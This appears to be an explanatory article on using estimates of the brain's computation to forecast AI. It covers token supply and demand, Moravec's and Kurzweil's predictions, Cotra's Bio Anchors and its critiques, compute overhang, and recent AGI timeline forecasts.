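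Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so in the long run the chips' arithmetic speed limits the supply. By the end of 2026, supply would be about 1.7 billion to 68 billion tokens per second.

Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures probably include input tokens, and models much smaller than K2.6 process many of the tokens, so the chips of 2025 could have handled them easily.

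Heavy use by programmers would be harder to supply. Of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% were using AI every day in mid-2025. If they all used as many tokens as Meta's employees do, or as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips could supply even the higher figure with 25,000-token prompts, but only an eighth of it with 128,000-token prompts.

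If supply and demand keep growing at these rates, demand for the medium-length prompts would exceed the supply from Blackwell-class chips about ten months to three and a half years after Epoch AI published its estimates in May 2026. The range is wide because nobody knows how large the models serving today's demand are, or how many users will switch to smaller models as those improve. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and everyday users to move to cheaper ones. The 28% rise in B200 rental prices between May and November fits this forecast, but the reports of unsold servers in late November do not.

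Most counts of AI workers divide the total compute of a stock of chips by the compute one worker needs, as if nobody were using the chips for anything else. A company that wanted to run 100 million AI workers on existing hardware would have to outbid its current users, and each worker would have to earn more than its chips could earn in other uses.

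## What the comparison has been used to argue about AI timelines

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's FLOP/s to predict when human-level AI will arrive since at least the 1980s. Early forecasts depended on when affordable computers would be as fast as a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated when someone could afford to train a model of roughly the brain's size, and got a median date of about 2050. A similar calculation using growth rates measured since then gives about 2030. Most forecasters now rely mainly on other evidence.

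### Waiting for a $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second, a tenth of Carlsmith's midpoint. Moravec also estimated that the brain stores 100 TB, at one byte for each of 10^14 synapses.

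The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he estimated when the hardware would cost about $1,000. Because computer performance seemed to be doubling every year, he expected home computers to match the brain before 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, using 10^16 operations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2025, or by around 2020 with specialised chips, and a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructs how he dated the "singularity", a profound transformation of human life, to 2045. He expected that by then each year's new computers would have a billion times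 the capacity of all human brains combined.

Home computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed early. The RTX 4090, which NVIDIA released in 2022 for about $1,600, performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. But it has a tiny fraction of the memory he thought a brain needs. Moravec had noticed that computers tended to have one byte of memory for each instruction per second, but that ratio has since fallen sharply. A Rubin chip has one byte for every 61,000 FLOP/s at FP8.

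Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. At the RTX 4090's launch price, $1,000 bought about 5×10^13 FLOP/s, 1/200 of what he expected by 2025. Newer cards and lower-precision formats narrow the gap but don't close it. His forecast of the world's computing power may prove more accurate. He expected new computers to add at least 10^26 operations per second each year by the early 2030s. The world's AI chips had about 2×10^22 FLOP/s at the end of 2025, and if that total grows 3.4-fold a year, it will reach 10^26 around the end of 2032. That growth comes largely from companies buying far more chips, so it doesn't support his price forecast.

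The price of a home computer was also the wrong indicator to track. The most capable AI systems of 2026 run in data centres, where each rack serves many people at once. These systems can do some software tasks that take a person a week, but they still fall short of people on some work that requires judgment. Neither forecast has fully come true, though Kurzweil's date of 2029 no longer looks absurd.

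The best evidence for this approach is that AI has tended to improve when researchers got faster computers. Moravec pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 AI researchers mostly used machines that performed about a million instructions per second, even though computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. In the 1990s their machines began to double in speed every year, and programs for reading text and recognising speech started to work. The later success of large neural networks fits this pattern.

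The main objection is that a computer fast enough to run a mind still needs the software to do so. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it before 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but human-level AI did not follow. Carlsmith adds that creating the software by training takes far more computation than running it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games, which would take a person almost 1,400 years at ten games a day.

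Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software mattered. Moravec expected large factory computers to train robots' software once and then copy it into many cheaper machines, which is roughly how companies deploy AI now. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines running at 10^14 instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after his hardware date, so his hardware forecast is better read as the date when serious work could begin. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, whereas today's language models learned mostly from text. AI Impacts objects that he never showed reverse-engineering would happen as quickly as the hardware improved.

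Kurzweil also argued that an error in his brain estimate would hardly matter, because even if the brain's computation were 1,000 times greater than he estimated, the singularity would come only about eight years later. His argument assumes that computing per dollar grows about 2.4-fold a year. If growth is slower, the brain estimate matters a great deal to a forecast that depends only on chip prices. At the 27% a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, a 1,000-fold increase takes 29 years, and crossing the whole range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s takes 39.

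### Pricing a brain-sized training run

In her 2020 draft report, usually called "Bio Anchors", Cotra tried to estimate what the missing software would cost. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* and Epoch AI both summarise the central version of her calculation, which has four steps.

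1. Start with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiply by ten, in case artificial networks are less efficient. The model then needs 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a person would take to process the same data. For text, that is three or four words.
2. Estimate how many parameters a network of that size would have, judging by existing networks, and how many training samples it would need. Larger networks need more.
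3. Choose an "effective horizon length", roughly how much data the model must process before a developer can tell whether a change to it helped. This might be one sentence for a simple question, or months of experience for running a research project.
4. Multiply the FLOP per subjective second by the horizon and the number of samples.

For example, the middle of Cotra's medium range of horizons is about 3×10^4 seconds, or a working day. Her total for that range centres on 3×10^34 FLOP, which implies about 10^14 samples.

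Cotra was unsure that this was the right comparison, so she combined it with others. All the totals below assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per sample | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
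| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 10^3 to 10^6 seconds per sample | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 10^6 to 10^9 seconds per sample | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average ancestor did as much computation as a nematode worm.

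She then estimated when anyone could afford that much computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the FLOP required every two to three years and that the price of a FLOP would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

A rough calculation shows where her date comes from. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks lasting days to months would cost around $10^18. If developers could eventually spend $10^12, the cost would have to fall by a factor of a million. If algorithms and prices each improved twofold every two and a half years, that would take 25 years, until 2046.

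Cotra's full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036.

Karnofsky thought the method was more likely to give dates that were too late than too early, because researchers might find a much cheaper way to build such a system. The dates could still be too early if computation isn't the bottleneck. For example, a developer who could afford the chips might have no way to give a model millions of attempts at a task like running a laboratory.

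### A lifetime of brain computation

A simpler estimate assumes that a machine could learn with as much computation as a person uses in growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP (Davidson used 3×10^25), twenty times the lifetime figure. Epoch AI has estimated about 5×10^26 for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, 500 times the lifetime figure. No published totals exist for the leading models of late 2026. If the largest runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they now take about 2×10^27 FLOP, 2,000 times the lifetime figure.

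If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training GPT-4 took at least as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime. GPT-4 was still less capable than an adult at most kinds of work, so that much computation was clearly not enough with the methods of the time. At the top of the range of brain estimates, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training reached that amount, but GPT-4's did not.

Cotra expected the plain product to be too low, since engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. The product would also have implied that DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had a good chance of using enough computation for transformative AI. She therefore raised the anchor to 10^28, but gave it only 5% of the weight.

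The comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain. A language model starts from random weights. GPT-3 also trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a person who read without pause for 32 years would read about 5 billion. The model used far less computation per token than a brain estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s, but it needed many more tokens.

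### Why 2050 now looks too late

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, compares her forecast and Davidson's 2023 update of it with later data on effective compute, which is the computation used in the largest training runs multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the measured rate was 200%, a tripling.

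Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, but lowered it because she thought progress on a transformative model would be harder. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her forecasting model. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on difficult tasks, where there is more room for improvement, than on the fairly easy classification task in the earlier study.

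The essay describes human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude away. Starting from 2020, covering that distance would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or 12 years at 10.7-fold. The resulting dates, 2042 and 2032, are close to those from Davidson's model, which originally gave 2043 and then gave 2030 when John Crox updated it with the newer growth rates in 2025.

This shows which input mattered most, but it doesn't confirm that the model is right. The essay's evidence for 2030 is that it matches what many other people now expect, and they could all be wrong. The model can also produce very different dates depending on its inputs. One forecaster got a median of about 2030 by changing each of Cotra's inputs to the value they preferred, and a critic replied that these choices might just reflect what the forecaster already believed.

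The brain estimate matters less than the growth rate of training compute. Raising the estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s multiplies the size of the model by 10,000. If the number of training samples grows in proportion, total training compute rises by up to eight orders of magnitude. That increase would take about eight years if training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and about fourteen if it grows 3.6-fold. These delays are large, but much smaller than the 39 years that the same range adds to a forecast based on chip prices alone.

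Cotra's assumption about model size fits the AI of 2026 badly. If frontier models use 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token, and a subjective second is about five tokens, they use 5×10^11 to 5×10^12 FLOP per subjective second. Her central estimate was 10^16, at least 2,000 times more. These models already do day-long software tasks, so her calculation probably overestimated the model size needed for a lot of skilled work.

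Her longer horizons may also have been too pessimistic. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which gives almost immediate feedback, and then practise on longer tasks. If training with mostly short feedback produces a model that can work for days, the shorter anchors become more plausible. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the short anchor is ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours, yet AGI hasn't arrived. This confuses the length of task a model can do with the amount of experience it needs for each lesson in training.

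### Does biology limit how engineers build AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, so knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in predicting how much the first AGI will need.

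In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with that knowledge needs. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no good measure of what researchers know and almost no idea how much computing power a builder would need. Extrapolating the graph therefore can't give them a date.

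Cotra had assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation required at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought this badly understated the effect of new ideas. By his calculation, her rate implied that researchers using only 2006 techniques could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. Yet in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers. He also noted that the 2050 forecast in Cotra's 2020 report fit Platt's law, an old joke among forecasters that strong AI is always predicted to be thirty years away.

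Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the report, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report was more useful for setting limits than for picking a date. Cotra had estimated the cost of one very wasteful way to build transformative AI. If engineers found a cheaper way, the AI would arrive sooner, so the date for the wasteful way is a soft upper limit. Cotra had made the same point in the report, although she treated her median as a central estimate because other obstacles could cause delays. On Platt's law, Karnofsky said his own median was forty years away, and he knew people who had used the same report to reach medians of fifteen years or less.

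Yudkowsky answered that even an upper limit holds only if the wasteful method would work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a design close to GPT's could probably work with decades of further innovation.

Later events favour Karnofsky on that point. Models have kept improving as developers scaled up networks descended from GPT-3, and no wholly new approach has replaced them. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, and he correctly attributed the error to underestimating how quickly knowledge would reduce the computation required. As an example of an idea that could reduce the computation needed for training, he gave mixture-of-experts, which most large models now use, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed.

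Yudkowsky's 20-watt comparison is less persuasive, because AI developers have found that more computation usually gives better results, but have not found that drawing more power for the same computation does. A brain estimate is therefore some evidence about how much computation is enough, but it is too imprecise, and too far from how engineers work, to predict a date without a good forecast of algorithms.

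### Compute overhang

The "compute overhang" argument is about how suddenly AI could change the world once it arrives. As soon as training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Unlike people, the copies don't each need twenty years of education. Moravec made this point in 1998, writing that each customer's copy of a speech program is "born" fully educated.

For a language model, the number of copies doesn't depend on any brain estimate. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and running takes about 2. The computation needed to train on D tokens is therefore enough to process 3D tokens afterwards, whatever the model's size. If training lasts T seconds and each copy processes r tokens per second, then:

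number of copies = 3D ÷ (T × r)

If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, the same chips could then process 5.2 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 620,000 copies at Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, or 19,000 to 190,000 at the rates GPT-5 needed for software tasks. These figures hold only if chips run models as efficiently as they train them, which in practice they often don't.

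The possible number of copies varies much more for a brain-like system. If it could learn from a single 32-year lifetime of experience, compressed into 100 days, the training chips could run only 117 copies at human speed. With Cotra's medium horizon and 2020 algorithms, they could run about 350 billion. Thirty years of algorithmic progress at the rate she expected would cut the training compute about 4,000-fold and reduce the number of copies to 85 million. If training takes more compute, human-level AI arrives later, but more copies can run when it does.

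The argument is strongest for AI research. If the copies could do that work, they could improve their own successors, and the company wouldn't need to find customers for them first. Yudkowsky raised a related question with Kurzweil in about 2004. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 but thought computers would keep improving at their usual pace for decades afterwards. Yudkowsky asked why AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people wouldn't speed up that improvement. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep the trend going.

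The change will be sudden only if the ability to do the work arrives suddenly, and so far it hasn't. Models have gradually become able to do longer tasks, and the millions of GPT-5 workers that OpenAI's chips could run in 2025 did not transform the economy. The overhang of chips is real, but it makes a sudden change possible rather than certain. It also doesn't help predict when the change will begin, since that depends on when someone has the software.

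### What forecasters use now

Recent forecasts mostly extrapolate from what AI systems can do. The original model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the length of the coding tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's mid-2026 update moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

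Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses a simpler calculation. It assumes that the length of tasks a model can do with 80% reliability doubles every 170 days, which puts month-long tasks about four years away. Four years is 8.6 doublings, or an almost 400-fold increase, so the calculation starts from tasks of about 25 minutes. According to the essay, growth in compute will probably slow near the end of that period, but progress on task length could also speed up.

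Neither calculation needs an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. Economic models such as *GATE* still use one, and so do people like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who argue that AI will take a long time because brains are far more powerful than Carlsmith thinks.

Forecasts still differ widely. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is more likely than not to arrive before 2028. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

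Legg's and Erdil's timelines differ partly because they are predicting different things. An AI could do most ordinary mental tasks years before machines took over every job, so both forecasts could turn out to be right.

Cotra's anchors show how much of the remaining gap other assumptions could explain. If the largest runs of late 2026 use 2×10^27 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, their effective compute is about 2×10^30 FLOP, the amount 2020 algorithms would need to match them. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor at two growth rates.

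| Anchor | 10.7-fold growth a year | 3.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (10^32 FLOP) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon (3×10^34 FLOP) | 2031 | 2034 |
| Long horizon (10^37 FLOP) | 2033 | 2039 |
| Evolution (10^41 FLOP) | 2037 | 2046 |

Short horizons and continued fast growth give a date close to Legg's, while long horizons and slower growth give one close to Erdil's. The three horizon rows use the same estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s, while the evolution row doesn't depend on it. Raising that estimate tenfold would make each horizon row's date about two years later in the fast column and less than four years later in the slow one.

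There is no sign that Legg or Erdil reasons this way, and both growth rates are guesses about the future. The faster one may be hard to sustain, since it depends partly on companies spending much more each year. Even so, two people who agreed on the brain's FLOP/s could disagree by a decade about when human-level AI will arrive.
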